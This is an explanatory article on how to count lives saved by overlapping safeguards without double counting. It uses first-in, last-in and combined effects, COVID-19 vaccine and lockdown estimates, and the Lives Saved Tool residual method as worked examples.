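# Attributing lives saved to overlapping safeguards without double counting

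## How separate counts of lives saved come to overlap

Public health agencies, charities and safety regulators often report how many lives they have saved. Most of the people they protect have more than one safeguard, meaning anything that lowers the chance of dying from some danger, such as a vaccine, a bed net, a seat belt, or a monitor that watches an AI system for dangerous behaviour. An evaluator can measure each safeguard's effect correctly and still get figures that add up to more or less than the number of people saved. The error comes from adding the figures, because each one compares two scenarios and the pair of scenarios differs from one figure to the next. The separate differences therefore need not sum to the total number of lives saved.

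### What a count of deaths averted claims

A claim to have saved lives compares what happened with a counterfactual, a specified alternative such as the same population in the same years without a given vaccine. Deaths averted are the deaths in the counterfactual minus the deaths in the actual world, over a stated period. *Calculating the future*, by the international vaccine alliance Gavi, estimates that Gavi's vaccines have prevented 18.8 million future deaths, and explains that this figure comes from a projection of a world without vaccines.

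Nobody can count the deaths that would have occurred without vaccination, so Toor, Echeverria-Londono and colleagues estimated them by simulation in *Lives saved with vaccination for 10 pathogens across 112 countries*. They ran 21 mathematical models of ten infections with and without vaccination, using the same randomly drawn parameters for both runs so that only vaccination differed. They estimate that vaccination between 2000 and 2030 averts 97 million deaths (95% credible interval 80 to 120 million).

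The subtraction gives a number but does not identify the people affected. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) shows why with a harmful exposure, where the logic is the same. Suppose that 24 former soldiers develop leukaemia in the 20 years after a nuclear test exposed them to radiation, and that a perfect comparison group leads us to expect 18 cases without the exposure. The excess is six. The radiation may have caused six leukaemias and had no effect on the other 18. Or it may have brought all 24 forward by five years, including six that would otherwise have fallen just outside the 20-year window. The radiation harmed six men in the first scenario and 24 in the second, and only strong biological assumptions can decide between them. *Premature Deaths, Statistical Lives, and Years of Life Lost* (Hammitt, Morfeld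 and colleagues, 2020) extends the point to deaths: mortality data alone, even from a randomised trial, cannot reveal how many deaths an exposure brought forward, because everyone exposed might die a little earlier or a small fraction might die much earlier. A figure for deaths averted has the same limit. It is the difference between deaths with and without a safeguard, and it usually cannot identify the people who were saved.

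A count of lives saved also means little unless its period is stated. Greenland and Robins give the example of Americans born in 1860 who developed rabies. The disease killed all of them, but they would all have died within 120 years of infection anyway, so rabies caused no excess deaths over that period. By the same reasoning, no safeguard reduces total deaths from all causes over a long enough period. The Vaccine Impact Modelling Consortium, the network of research groups behind the 97 million estimate, can count deaths averted by calendar year, over the lifetimes of everyone born in a given year, or by the year of vaccination. Toor and colleagues cite earlier consortium work on the same ten infections in 98 countries, which estimated 69 million deaths averted within the calendar years 2000 to 2030 and 120 million over the lifetimes of people born in those years.

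Lifetime totals of this kind stay well above zero because they count deaths from particular diseases. A child saved from measles by a vaccine will later die of something else, and if that cause is also one of the diseases counted, the same child can enter the total again.

### Three ways to compare

*Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* treats a person's outcome (1 for disease, 0 for none) as a function of all the risk factors at once, so each combination of their values defines a possible world. The same notation works for safeguards. D is the number of deaths in the period, and the brackets list the safeguards in force. Two safeguards, A and B, give four possible worlds, with death counts D(none), D(A), D(B) and D(A and B). At most one of these worlds is the actual one, so the death counts in the others have to be estimated.

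- The combined effect is the number of deaths averted by the whole set, compared with having none of it: D(none) − D(A and B).
- The first-in effect of A is the number of deaths that A averts when added to a world with none of the other safeguards: D(none) − D(A).
- The last-in effect of A is the number of deaths that A averts when all the others are already in place: D(B) − D(A and B).

All three are valid ways to count how many lives something saved. They give the same number when there is only one safeguard, which may be why people so often don't state the comparison they are making.

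### One child, two safeguards

Consider a hypothetical child who, without protection, would catch malaria from a mosquito bite one night and die of it. The child sleeps under a bed net, which stops the bite, and has also taken a preventive medicine, which would have killed the parasites. The net and the medicine are redundant safeguards, meaning that either alone would have been enough to prevent the death.

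A report by the Vaccine Impact Modelling Consortium gives the example of a child who faces two dangers in succession. Without a Hib vaccine, the child would die at three months of meningitis from Hib (*Haemophilus influenzae* type b, a bacterium). If the vaccine prevents that death, the child would die of measles at 15 months unless a measles vaccine prevents that too. The two vaccines are jointly necessary safeguards, meaning that both must work for the child to survive.

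| | Net and medicine (either is enough) | Hib and measles vaccines (both are needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths with neither safeguard | 1 | 1 |
| Deaths with only the net, or only the Hib vaccine | 0 | 1 |
| Deaths with only the medicine, or only the measles vaccine | 0 | 1 |
| Deaths with both safeguards | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of first-in effects | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Sum of last-in effects | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
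| Combined effect | 1 | 1 |

One child survives in each column, but adding the safeguards' separate effects does not give that count. Adding first-in effects counts the malaria child twice and misses the vaccinated child. Adding last-in effects does the reverse.

The reversal is no accident of these two stories. For any pair of safeguards, the sum of the first-in effects exceeds the combined effect by

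D(none) − D(A) − D(B) + D(A and B),

and the sum of the last-in effects falls short of it by the same quantity. The expression equals +1 for the malaria child and −1 for the vaccinated one. So the bare fact that somebody added up separate effects does not reveal whether the total is too high or too low. One needs to know how the safeguards relate and also which comparison produced the figures. Separate vaccine models tend to produce last-in effects, because each takes deaths from other diseases at rates that already reflect the other vaccines.

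Real populations mix the two relations, so the errors can cancel. Suppose that 100 children would all die without protection (again the numbers are constructed). Twenty need only safeguard A, 20 need only B, 30 would survive with either, and 30 need both. Each safeguard then has a first-in effect of 50 and a last-in effect of 50, and both sums equal the combined effect of 100. Yet the safeguards were redundant or jointly necessary for 60 of the children, so a correct sum is not evidence that they protect different people.

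When two dangers kill only in combination, removing either one prevents the death, so the safeguards against them are redundant. When each danger would kill alone, both have to be removed. Our World in Data's *Why isn't it possible to sum up the death toll* (2023) illustrates dangers that combine with a camel whose back breaks under its whole load, so that removing either the hay bale or the rider would save it. The article then considers five hypothetical people who died after some mixture of smoking, alcohol and hepatitis C infection. Removing hepatitis C alone would prevent three of the deaths (60%), and so would removing smoking alone. Removing both would prevent four (80%), not the 120% that adding the separate figures gives, so at least two of the five would have been saved by removing either risk factor alone.

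Those percentages are attributable fractions, the share of cases or deaths that would not occur if one risk factor were removed. Each fraction assumes that the other risk factors remain, so it corresponds to the first-in effect of a safeguard, and the fractions tend to add up to too high a total when risk factors reinforce each other.

### Where the overlap comes from

The most familiar source of overlap is a single death that several safeguards could each have prevented. *The Promise of Prevention*, a study of four preventable risk factors in the United States, gives the example of people who smoke and also have high blood pressure. Some of their deaths from cardiovascular disease would have been averted either by not smoking or by lowering their blood pressure. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* adds up the shares of deaths from oesophageal cancer that the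 Global Burden of Disease study of 2017 assigned to five risk factors: 39.1% to smoking, 31.8% to alcohol, 18.6% to high body mass index, 19.0% to a diet low in fruit and 7.3% to chewing tobacco. The shares sum to 115.8%, so some deaths must have been counted more than once. The total reveals overlap only when it exceeds 100%, and five shares that summed to 85% could overlap just as much.

Counts can also overlap because the same person can be saved from death more than once over time, which may be called repeated saving. The child with the two vaccines is the clearest example. A count of rescues correctly records two, but it would be wrong to read that as two people saved. Toor and colleagues acknowledge that one person's death can enter their calculations more than once when they combine diseases. They do not adjust the 97 million for this, but they do adjust a separate estimate that 52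 million more children born between 2000 and 2030 would die before age five without the vaccines.

Overlap can also arise with only one safeguard, if several organisations contributed to it. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a project with benefit x that needs four organisations. If any one of them withdrew, the whole benefit would be lost, so each can truthfully claim x, and their claims sum to 4x although the project produced only x. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, calls this calculation counterfactual impact. It is a last-in effect with people in place of safeguards, and he shows that the claims can sum to too much or too little. When two donors each give $1,000 to a $2,000 project worth 15 units of benefit, their claims sum to 30. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, so the world would still have had it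 if one of them had not, and their claims sum to zero.

These sources of overlap can combine. If each of the two vaccines in the Hib and measles case needed four organisations, eight organisations could each report one life saved, and every report would be true on its own terms, although they would all refer to the same child. Correcting only for the two diseases would leave four claims to that child, and correcting only for the organisations would leave two.

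### Which number answers which question

Much of the confusion goes away once one asks what the number is for. To count how many people a whole programme saved, one can compare deaths with all the safeguards in place to deaths with none. That single comparison gives their combined effect, so there is no need to add up separate counts for each safeguard.

A ministry that wants to know what it would lose by dropping one safeguard needs that safeguard's last-in effect. For the malaria child, the net and the medicine each have a last-in effect of zero. But if the ministry dropped both, the child would die, because the medicine's effect is zero only while the net stays. Each last-in effect measures the effect of removing one safeguard from the full set, so the ministry has to recalculate the others after each removal. A ministry with no safeguards yet needs first-in effects to choose where to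 begin.

Assigning credit means dividing a fixed total among the safeguards, which no comparison between two worlds does. It takes a rule, such as the Shapley value, which averages a safeguard's added effect over every order in which the set could be introduced. Under any rule, credit is a poor guide to action. The philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated this with two rescue missions, which Carter retells in *Dilemmas*. In the first, a hundred miners will drown unless four people stand on a platform to raise a lift, and five people are available. If all five stand there, an equal division credits each with 20 lives. One of them could instead save ten people alone elsewhere, but would get more credit for staying. If that person stays, the ten die, even though the other four would have raised the lift anyway. In the second mission, only four people are available, all of them are needed, and one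 could save 50 lives elsewhere. An equal share of the hundred is 25, so that person would get more credit for leaving, and a hundred people would die so that 50 could be saved.

Even when the aim is to honour past work, people can assign credit using different ideas of what a safeguard did. Greenland and Robins describe a soldier whom a machine-gun bullet kills ten seconds before an artillery shell explodes in his trench. The bullet caused his death, even though the shell would have killed him ten seconds later. In the malaria case, the net stopped the mosquito and the medicine was not needed. Someone who credits the safeguard that stopped the harm will give all the credit to the net, although the child would have lived without the net.

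The share of credit each safeguard gets also depends on the unit counted. *Why choice of metric matters in public health analyses* divides the credit for the fall in US deaths from coronary heart disease between 1980 and 2000 in two ways. Better treatment accounts for 52% of the deaths prevented or postponed, and healthier risk factors account for 48%. But treatment accounts for only 35% of the years of life gained, because each death it averted added about 6.9 years of life, compared with 13.7 for each death averted through healthier risk factors.

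## Choosing the comparison and estimating each safeguard's effect

Before estimating deaths averted, an evaluator has to specify the comparison, which involves six choices:

- the population whose deaths count
- the period, with its start and end dates
- the outcome, such as deaths from one disease, deaths from all causes or years of life lost
- the safeguards that the counterfactual removes
- the safeguards that it leaves in place
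- what people would have done instead, without the safeguards that it removes

Estimates of lives saved depend heavily on the comparison chosen and the effect estimated for each safeguard. Two widely reported estimates for COVID-19 vaccination are 19.8 million and 2.5 million lives saved, even though the smaller estimate covers a longer period.

### Two totals for COVID-19 vaccines

In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) fitted a model of transmission and vaccination separately to each of 185 countries and territories, then ran it again with no vaccines. When they fitted the model to officially reported COVID-19 deaths, they estimated that vaccination averted 14.4 million deaths (95% credible interval 13.7 to 15.9 million) from 8 December 2020 to 8 December 2021. When they fitted it to excess mortality, meaning deaths above the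 number expected in normal years, the estimate rose to 19.8 million (19.1 to 20.4 million).

Those two totals differ only because they use different records of deaths. The choice of record matters most in poor countries, where many deaths never reach official statistics. The estimate of lives saved in low-income countries is about 20,000 with reported deaths and 180,000 with excess mortality. The intervals around the two global totals do not overlap. Each interval covers uncertainty about transmission and vaccine efficacy for one chosen comparison and data source, so a narrow interval does not show that other reasonable choices would give a similar answer.

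The estimate also depends on the population and period it covers. Watson and colleagues left out China, partly because its size would have had a large influence on the total. New Zealand had so little infection before the Omicron variant spread in late 2021 that vaccines had few deaths to avert until then. A count that stops in December 2021 therefore misses nearly all their benefit there.

The estimate of 19.8 million deaths averted comes from comparing the actual vaccination campaign with no vaccines at all. Someone deciding how to share vaccines between countries needs a different comparison. By the same model's estimate, about 600,000 more deaths would have been averted if every country had met the World Health Organization's target of fully vaccinating 40% of its eligible population by the end of the period.

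Restrictions on daily life were the other main safeguard, and for them the last two choices on the list are hard to separate. Watson and colleagues used the real world's transmission trend in their simulation of a world without vaccines. That trend is the number of people each infected person would infect if nobody were immune, and it reflects how much people were mixing. The researchers explain that they made no adjustment because they could not predict how governments and the public would have behaved without vaccines. But some countries relaxed their restrictions in 2021 because so many people had been vaccinated, and the simulation has those countries relaxing them even without vaccines.

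A hypothetical country vaccinates its population, reopens and has 20,000 deaths. Without vaccines, it would have had 100,000 deaths if it had reopened and 30,000 if it had kept its restrictions. The vaccines averted 80,000 deaths on the first comparison and 10,000 on the second. Both figures are correct, but the second leaves out the benefit of reopening, which the vaccines made possible, because a count of deaths does not include it.

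The results of Watson and colleagues show some evidence of this. Vaccination averted about 53 deaths per 10,000 doses in the European region and 35 in the Western Pacific region, although both had access to similar types of vaccine. They attribute the difference to countries such as New Zealand, which pursued a policy of eliminating the virus. Transmission there stayed low even in the simulation without vaccines, so there were fewer deaths for vaccines to avert.

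The smaller total comes from Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2025), in *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020-2024*. They did not simulate an epidemic. For each age group they multiplied four quantities:

deaths averted = vaccinated people × share who would have caught the virus × share of infections that would have been fatal × vaccine effectiveness against death

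For people over 70 living outside care homes, Ioannidis and colleagues assumed that 20% of those vaccinated would have caught the virus before Omicron, that 1.8% of those infections would have been fatal, and that vaccination prevented 75% of the deaths. For every million people vaccinated, that gives 1,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.018 × 0.75 = 2,700 deaths averted. For the Omicron period, they assumed that everyone would have caught the virus, that the fatality rate was a third as high, and that effectiveness was 50%, which gives another 3,000. People infected before vaccination add far fewer averted deaths to the estimate. The total across all groups is 2.5 million deaths averted up to October 2024. Changing one assumption at a time gives totals from 1.4 to 4.0 million, and changing two together gives 1.0 to 6.0 million.

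| | Watson and colleagues | Ioannidis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 185 countries and territories, without China | The world |
| Period | December 2020 to December 2021 | Start of vaccination to October 2024 |
| Outcome | COVID-19 deaths, inferred from reported deaths or excess mortality | COVID-19 deaths among vaccinated people |
| Safeguards removed | All COVID-19 vaccines | All COVID-19 vaccines |
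| Safeguards left in place | Restrictions as they actually were | Not modelled separately, but reflected in the assumed infection rate |
| What people do without vaccines | Mix as much as they did in reality | Catch the virus at an assumed rate: 20% before Omicron, 100% during it |
| Deaths averted | 14.4 or 19.8 million | 2.5 million |

### Where the gap comes from

The fairest comparison covers nearly the same months and the same outcome. Ioannidis and colleagues place 1.1 million of their estimated averted deaths before Omicron, about one-thirteenth of the 14.4 million that Watson and colleagues estimate from reported deaths.

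Some of the gap arises because the formula leaves out people who escaped infection because others were vaccinated. Watson and colleagues include them but attribute 79% of their larger total to direct protection of the vaccinated. If the same share applied to the 14.4 million, direct protection would account for about 11.4 million, so most of the gap would remain.

The assumed infection rate is a bigger difference. It is part of the counterfactual, since nobody can observe how many vaccinated people would have caught the virus without the vaccine. Ioannidis and colleagues call this quantity very uncertain because it depends on how strict other measures would have been. But even if they had assumed that every vaccinated person would have caught the virus before Omicron, which is five times the rate they used, their formula would give only about 5.4 million deaths averted. The remaining difference,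 a factor of two or more, must therefore come from the number of people vaccinated, the fatality rate or vaccine effectiveness.

Ioannidis and colleagues argue that the earlier model used fatality rates that were too high and effectiveness figures that reflected only short-term protection. These inputs depend on the counterfactual as well as on data. In the model of Watson and colleagues, vaccination reduces the number of days on which hospitals are overwhelmed, so infections are deadlier in the world without vaccines. We cannot determine from fatality rates measured in real populations how deadly the virus would have been in that world.

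Neither total subtracts deaths that the vaccines caused. Ioannidis and colleagues put these at very roughly 20,000 worldwide, about 1% of the deaths averted. The omission hardly affects the total, but it could matter for groups with little to gain from vaccination.

### Safeguards that arrive together

Removing all the vaccines at once is at least a clear comparison. It's much harder to estimate the separate effects of several safeguards that were introduced within days of each other, as European restrictions were in March 2020.

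Flaxman, Ghani and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, studied five kinds of measure in 11 countries up to 4 May 2020: self-isolation of people with symptoms, social distancing, bans on public events, school closures and lockdowns. Their model worked backwards from daily deaths to estimate transmission several weeks earlier. *The coronavirus response*, a critical review of pandemic modelling, quotes the two results that drew most attention, that the measures together averted 3.1 million deaths (2.8 to 3.5 million) and that lockdown alone reduced transmission by 81% (75% to 87%). Flaxman and colleagues added that the measures came so close together that the individual effects of the measures other than lockdown were "not identifiable".

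According to a summary by the University of Washington (2020), the average reproduction number, the number of people each infected person goes on to infect, fell from 3.8 to 0.66, or about 17% of its original level. Suppose the effects of measures multiply. If lockdown removed 81% of transmission, the other four measures together removed only about 9% of what remained. But if lockdown removed 58% and the other four removed 58% of what remained, transmission would have fallen to about the same level. When measures start on the same day everywhere, the death counts fit both explanations equally well, and data on more deaths or more countries would not help distinguish them.

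The measures began a few days apart, and their order and spacing differed between countries. Those differences are the only evidence for dividing the effect among the measures. To use them, the model assumes, among other things, that each measure works equally well in every country, so it can use data from a country that closed its schools early to estimate what school closures did elsewhere. Nature Asia's press release on the paper calls this assumption a limitation and notes that the effectiveness of lockdown varied between countries.

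The team's earlier report, *Estimating the number of infections and the impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, also assumes that transmission changes as soon as a measure begins, rather than gradually as people change their behaviour. Suppose people began staying at home after the first announcements and went out less each day for two weeks. If lockdown came midway through, a model that allows only sudden drops could attribute to lockdown a decline that was already under way. The time from infection to death also varies from person to person, so deaths show only roughly when transmission fell. Lewis (2020), a critic of the paper, reported that the estimated effects of the measures changed considerably when two of them took effect over a few days instead of at once. His analysis is a blog post rather than a reviewed paper, but it tests the assumption likely to matter most.

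The combined total is better supported than its division between measures, but it also depends on a counterfactual. Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020), in a commentary on the paper, object that the reproduction number falls automatically as people become immune, and that voluntary changes in behaviour can also reduce it. The first objection matters little unless many people had already been infected. If 5% of a population were immune, the number would fall by roughly 5%, compared with the estimated fall of 83%. The second objection is stronger, because people who see hospitals filling up are likely to avoid crowds even without government orders. A comparison with unchanged behaviour credits the government's measures with the effect of that caution too.

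The authors defended a large effect for lockdown but said they could not separate the effects of the other four measures. In Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths*, Flaxman attributes the estimated 3.1 million deaths prevented to the measures as a set. That seems reasonable for the total, but the 81% for lockdown depends on the same assumptions that would be needed to separate the other measures. If we cannot tell from the data how much the earlier measures did, we also cannot be sure how much lockdown added.

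Some recent work estimates the combined effect of several measures without dividing it among them. In *Estimating the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 transmission in the Netherlands*, Backer, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2025) estimate how much whole sets of measures reduced transmission, and cite interactions between measures as one reason they are difficult to assess. This approach does not give each measure's separate effect, but it produces an estimate that the data can support.

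### What each research design can identify

For two safeguards, A and B, there are four death counts: with neither, with A alone, with B alone and with both. Research designs differ in how many of these counts they let researchers observe.

A factorial trial measures deaths under every combination of safeguards because it randomly assigns people to each one. In a hypothetical trial with 10,000 people in each of four groups, 100 people die with neither safeguard, 50 with A alone, 60 with B alone and 40 with both. A's first-in effect is 50 deaths averted, its last-in effect is 20, and the combined effect of A and B is 60. Trial reports often pool the groups and compare everyone who received A with everyone who did not. Here that gives 35 deaths averted per 10,000 people, which is the average of A's first-in and last-in effects and does not show how much A and B overlap.

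Measuring the overlap takes more data than measuring the pooled effect. In this trial the two first-in effects, 50 and 40, add up to 30 more than the combined effect. If deaths occur independently, the 95% interval around that 30 runs from about −1 to 61, so the trial cannot rule out zero overlap. The interval around the pooled effect of 35 is half as wide, from about 20 to 50. A trial can therefore show that A saves lives without showing whether A and B save the same people. Testing every combination also doubles the number of groups with each added safeguard, so ten safeguards would need 1,024 groups.

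Trials that randomise individuals also miss part of a safeguard's benefit when the danger is infectious, because people who have the safeguard help protect those who don't. Researchers would have to randomise whole communities to capture that benefit. Withholding a safeguard for a trial may also be unethical when the danger is deadly and good evidence already supports the safeguard.

When places introduce a safeguard at different times, researchers can use those differences to estimate its effect. Agrawal, Sood and Whaley (2023) compared weekly excess deaths in 43 countries that introduced vaccines at different dates and speeds in *The Impact of the Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign on All-Cause Mortality*, a working paper without peer review. Their main measure was the share of the population fully vaccinated, with the weight given to each vaccination falling by 3% per week to account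 for waning protection. They gave each country its own average level of deaths and its own curved trend over time, then estimated the effect from departures from that trend as vaccination increased. CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months* reports the result as 1.14 million deaths averted in those countries by August 2021. Agrawal and colleagues then applied the estimated effect to 141 countries and obtained 2.36 million.

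The method assumes that, without vaccination, each country's deaths would have followed their existing trend. Permanent differences between countries do not bias the estimate, even though countries with fewer excess deaths before vaccination later vaccinated more people. A new variant that arrived at the same time as the vaccines would distort the result.

Agrawal and colleagues' design also implies a different counterfactual from Watson and colleagues'. If vaccination led people to go out more, the resulting deaths lower the estimated benefit of the vaccines, unless the country's own trend absorbs them. In Watson and colleagues' simulation, people go out just as much without vaccines. This could explain part of the difference between Agrawal and colleagues' estimate of 2.36 million and Watson and colleagues' 19.8 million, along with the shorter period and smaller set of countries behind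 the lower figure. But 2.36 million is about twice what Ioannidis and colleagues estimate for the whole period before Omicron, although it counts excess deaths from all causes rather than COVID-19 deaths alone.

A staggered design can only compare combinations of safeguards that were actually in place. If every country introduced A before B, the data contain death counts with neither, with A alone and with both, but none with B alone. We can then estimate the first-in effect of A and the last-in effect of B, but not the first-in effect of B or the last-in effect of A. Vaccines reached countries that already had restrictions, better hospital treatment and some immunity from past infection, so the vaccine estimate describes what vaccines added to those protections. The estimate is also an average over an effect that shrank as coverage rose. By the time 80% of a population was vaccinated, one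 more percentage point averted about a tenth as many deaths as at the start, since the people at highest risk had usually been vaccinated first and transmission had already fallen.

A simulation can produce all four death counts, including those for combinations that no country ever tried, so it is the only practical option for many questions about overlap. But the model's equations specify how the safeguards interact, so if a modeller assumes that A and B act independently, the output is not evidence that they do. In the most useful simulations, modellers take the main effects from trials or staggered introductions and vary the assumed interaction to see how much the answer changes.

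### When people receive protection at different dates

Many studies of COVID-19 vaccines used weekly records of deaths among vaccinated and unvaccinated people to estimate the deaths "directly averted" among the vaccinated, without a factorial trial or a full simulation. In *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program*, Jia, Boyer and colleagues define this quantity exactly for the case where people are vaccinated on different dates, and show that the usual method can overestimate it.

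Their definition holds everyone else's vaccination as it actually was and asks what each vaccinated person gained from their own. Suppose that some people receive a vaccine at the start, some receive it later and some never do. Let *n*₀ and *n*₁ be the sizes of the early and late groups, and let *r*₀, *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the risks of dying by the end of the study in the early, late and never-vaccinated groups. The number of deaths directly averted is

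*n*₀(*r*₂ − *r*₀) + *n*₁(*r*₂ − *r*₁).

In a trial that assigns vaccination dates at random, the observed risks in the three groups give an unbiased estimate.

In the usual method, which Jia and colleagues call the hazard difference estimator, researchers calculate each week's death rates among vaccinated and not-yet-vaccinated people who are still alive. They multiply the difference by the number of living vaccinated people, then add up the weekly results. Studies in Israel, Chile, Brazil and Japan used versions of this method.

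Jia and colleagues illustrate the error with an example of six people over two periods. Two people are vaccinated at the start, two are due for vaccination at the start of the second period, and two are never vaccinated. In the first period, one person in the late group dies before vaccination, and one person in the never-vaccinated group also dies. In the second period, the other never-vaccinated person dies and all three vaccinated people survive. Because both people in the never-vaccinated group died, we would expect the other four to have died without the vaccine. One of them did die, so the vaccine saved three.

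The hazard difference estimator gives four lives saved. In the first period, half of the four unvaccinated people die, so the method counts one of the two people vaccinated at the start as saved. In the second period, the only unvaccinated person left dies, a death rate of 100%, so the method counts all three vaccinated survivors as saved. But one of those three was already counted in the first period. Without the vaccine, that person would probably have died then and would not have been alive to be saved in the second period. This is repeated saving with only one safeguard and one disease.

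The method is biased whenever the vaccine has an effect, but the size of the bias depends on how quickly unvaccinated people leave the group still at risk. Jia and colleagues simulated an epidemic in which 20% of people received a vaccine on day 0 and 30% on day 60. When the vaccine was 90% effective against infection and the virus spread quickly, the estimator greatly overestimated infections averted, because many unvaccinated people had already been infected by the second period. It overestimated deaths averted only trivially when 10% or fewer of infections were fatal, because most unvaccinated people were still alive. With realistic values, the error was large for measles infections, small for influenza and COVID-19 infections, and trivial for deaths from all three.

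So this bias probably explains little of the disagreement over COVID-19 deaths. Differences between people who accept a vaccine and those who don't are a greater concern for these studies. Vaccinated people may be more careful in general, or older and more likely to die if infected. The estimators that Jia and colleagues analyse assume a trial without such differences.

Researchers often describe the deaths that a vaccination programme directly averted as a lower limit on all the deaths it averted, because vaccination also reduces infection among other people. Jia and colleagues show that this is true only if the effect on other people is not harmful overall. It can be harmful if conditions change over time, for example if vaccination delays an epidemic until the virus has become more deadly.

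The word "direct" can also refer to different comparisons. Jia and colleagues define the direct effect as a last-in effect, the effect of vaccinating a person when everyone else is already vaccinated. Infection is then less common, so there is less risk to remove. Watson and colleagues simulated a world in which vaccines protect recipients but do not slow transmission, so infection is more common. Suppose a vaccine prevents 90% of deaths, and an unvaccinated person's risk of dying is 10 in 1,000 if vaccination does not slow transmission and 4 in 1,000 if it does. The direct effect per 1,000 vaccinated people is 9 deaths averted under Watson and colleagues' comparison and 3.6 under Jia and colleagues'.

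### The statement to publish with a figure

A published figure should come with a statement that covers the six choices, the method and whatever the total leaves out. For the larger COVID-19 vaccine estimate, it could read as follows:

Vaccination averted an estimated 19.8 million COVID-19 deaths in 185 countries and territories, excluding China, between 8 December 2020 and 8 December 2021. This estimate compares what happened with a world in which nobody received a COVID-19 vaccine but people mixed as much as they actually did. It includes deaths averted among unvaccinated people through lower transmission, and does not subtract deaths caused by the vaccines. It comes from a transmission model fitted to excess mortality, and its 95% credible interval of 19.1 to 20.4 million does not cover uncertainty about how people would have behaved without vaccines. Fitting the model to reported COVID-19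 deaths instead gives 14.4 million deaths averted.

The statement should also warn readers against adding the figure to estimates for other safeguards unless someone has checked how they overlap. For example, European restrictions are said to have averted 3.1 million deaths by May 2020. Some of the people whom the restrictions saved would have died of COVID-19 in 2021 without a vaccine, so they are in both totals even though the two periods do not overlap.

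## Combining safeguards against the same cause of death

When two safeguards act on the same cause of death, an evaluator can avoid double counting by applying the second one's effect only to the deaths that remain after the first. This method requires just the coverage and effectiveness of each safeguard, and planners in health and road safety use it. But it gives the right total only under certain assumptions about who receives the safeguards and how they work together.

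### The residual method

The Lives Saved Tool is free software that estimates how many deaths among mothers and young children a country could prevent by expanding any of about 70 interventions. *Overview of the Lives Saved Tool (LiST)* (Walker, Tam and Friberg, 2013) explains the calculation with an example of 10,000 deaths from diarrhoea among children aged 1 to 59 months. In this example, a new vaccine reaches 50% of children and prevents 50% of these deaths among those who receive it.

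1. Coverage times effectiveness gives the share of deaths that the vaccine averts: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
2. A quarter of 10,000 is 2,500, so 7,500 deaths remain.
3. A second intervention with the same coverage and effectiveness averts a quarter of the remaining 7,500, which is 1,875, and leaves 5,625.

The combined effect is 4,375 deaths averted. Adding the two first-in effects of 2,500 would give 5,000, which is 625 too many. For any number of interventions, the rule is

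remaining deaths = initial deaths × (1 − coverage₁ × effectiveness₁) × (1 − coverage₂ × effectiveness₂) × …

The order in which the interventions are applied does not change this total, but it does change how many deaths each one appears to avert, so the tool needs a separate rule for dividing the credit.

The formula starts from deaths without any of the interventions, but recorded deaths usually reflect some existing coverage. In that case, each factor becomes (1 − new coverage × effectiveness) / (1 − old coverage × effectiveness). Raising the coverage of a 50% effective vaccine from 50% to 100% multiplies recorded deaths by 0.5/0.75, so they fall by one-third. Multiplying the increase in coverage by the effectiveness gives a fall of only a quarter, which is too low because the unvaccinated half of the children account for two-thirds of recorded deaths.

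Walker and colleagues cite three studies in which the tool's estimates closely matched measured falls in mortality. One of them examined the expansion of bed nets, so it mainly tests the estimate for nets and hardly tests how the tool combines interventions.

### Why effects must be specific to a cause

Suppose a region has 10,000 child deaths from diarrhoea and 10,000 from pneumonia. Two safeguards reach every child, and trials show that each one alone reduces total deaths by 25%. Applying the residual method to total deaths leaves 20,000 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 11,250 deaths.

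That answer is wrong whether the safeguards prevent the same disease or different ones. If one halves diarrhoea deaths and the other halves pneumonia deaths, 5,000 of each remain, or 10,000 in all. (This ignores children who are saved from one disease and then die of the other.) If both halve diarrhoea deaths, 2,500 diarrhoea deaths and all 10,000 pneumonia deaths remain, or 12,500 in all. The two trial results are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from them which total is right. A safeguard's effect on total deaths also depends on the local mix of diseases. Where diarrhoea causes only 10% of deaths, a vaccine that halves diarrhoea deaths reduces total deaths by 5%.

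So the evaluator should multiply within each cause of death and then add across causes. The same reasoning applies within a broad category such as road crashes. The US National Academies' *Guidelines for the Development and Application of Crash Modification Factors* (2022) describe a place where motorcycles account for 40% of crashes and pedestrians for 20%. If one measure halves motorcycle crashes and another halves pedestrian crashes, together they reduce all crashes by 30% (20% plus 10%), whereas multiplying would give 28%.

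### Who receives both safeguards

Even within one cause of death, multiplying coverage figures assumes that children who receive one safeguard are neither more nor less likely to receive the other. In the diarrhoea example, 25% of children would then receive both interventions, 50% would receive only one, and 25% would receive neither. But the same coverage figures could fit very different distributions.

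| How the two interventions are distributed | Children with both | Children with one | Children with neither | Deaths remaining | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 25% | 50% | 25% | 5,625 | 4,375 |
| The same half of children receive both | 50% | 0% | 50% | 6,250 | 3,750 |
| Each child receives exactly one | 0% | 100% | 0% | 5,000 | 5,000 |

These totals assume that each intervention halves a child's remaining risk. The first intervention a child receives cuts the original risk by half, and the second cuts it by another quarter, so giving both to the same children averts fewer deaths than giving them to different children.

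The only extra figure the evaluator needs is the share of children who receive both:

share of deaths averted = coverage₁ × effectiveness₁ + coverage₂ × effectiveness₂ − share with both × effectiveness₁ × effectiveness₂

In this example, each additional percentage point of children who have both interventions reduces the total by 25 deaths. The Lives Saved Tool takes most of its coverage figures from household surveys, which often ask about several interventions for the same child. An evaluator can then count the children who have both instead of assuming that coverage of one is independent of coverage of the other.

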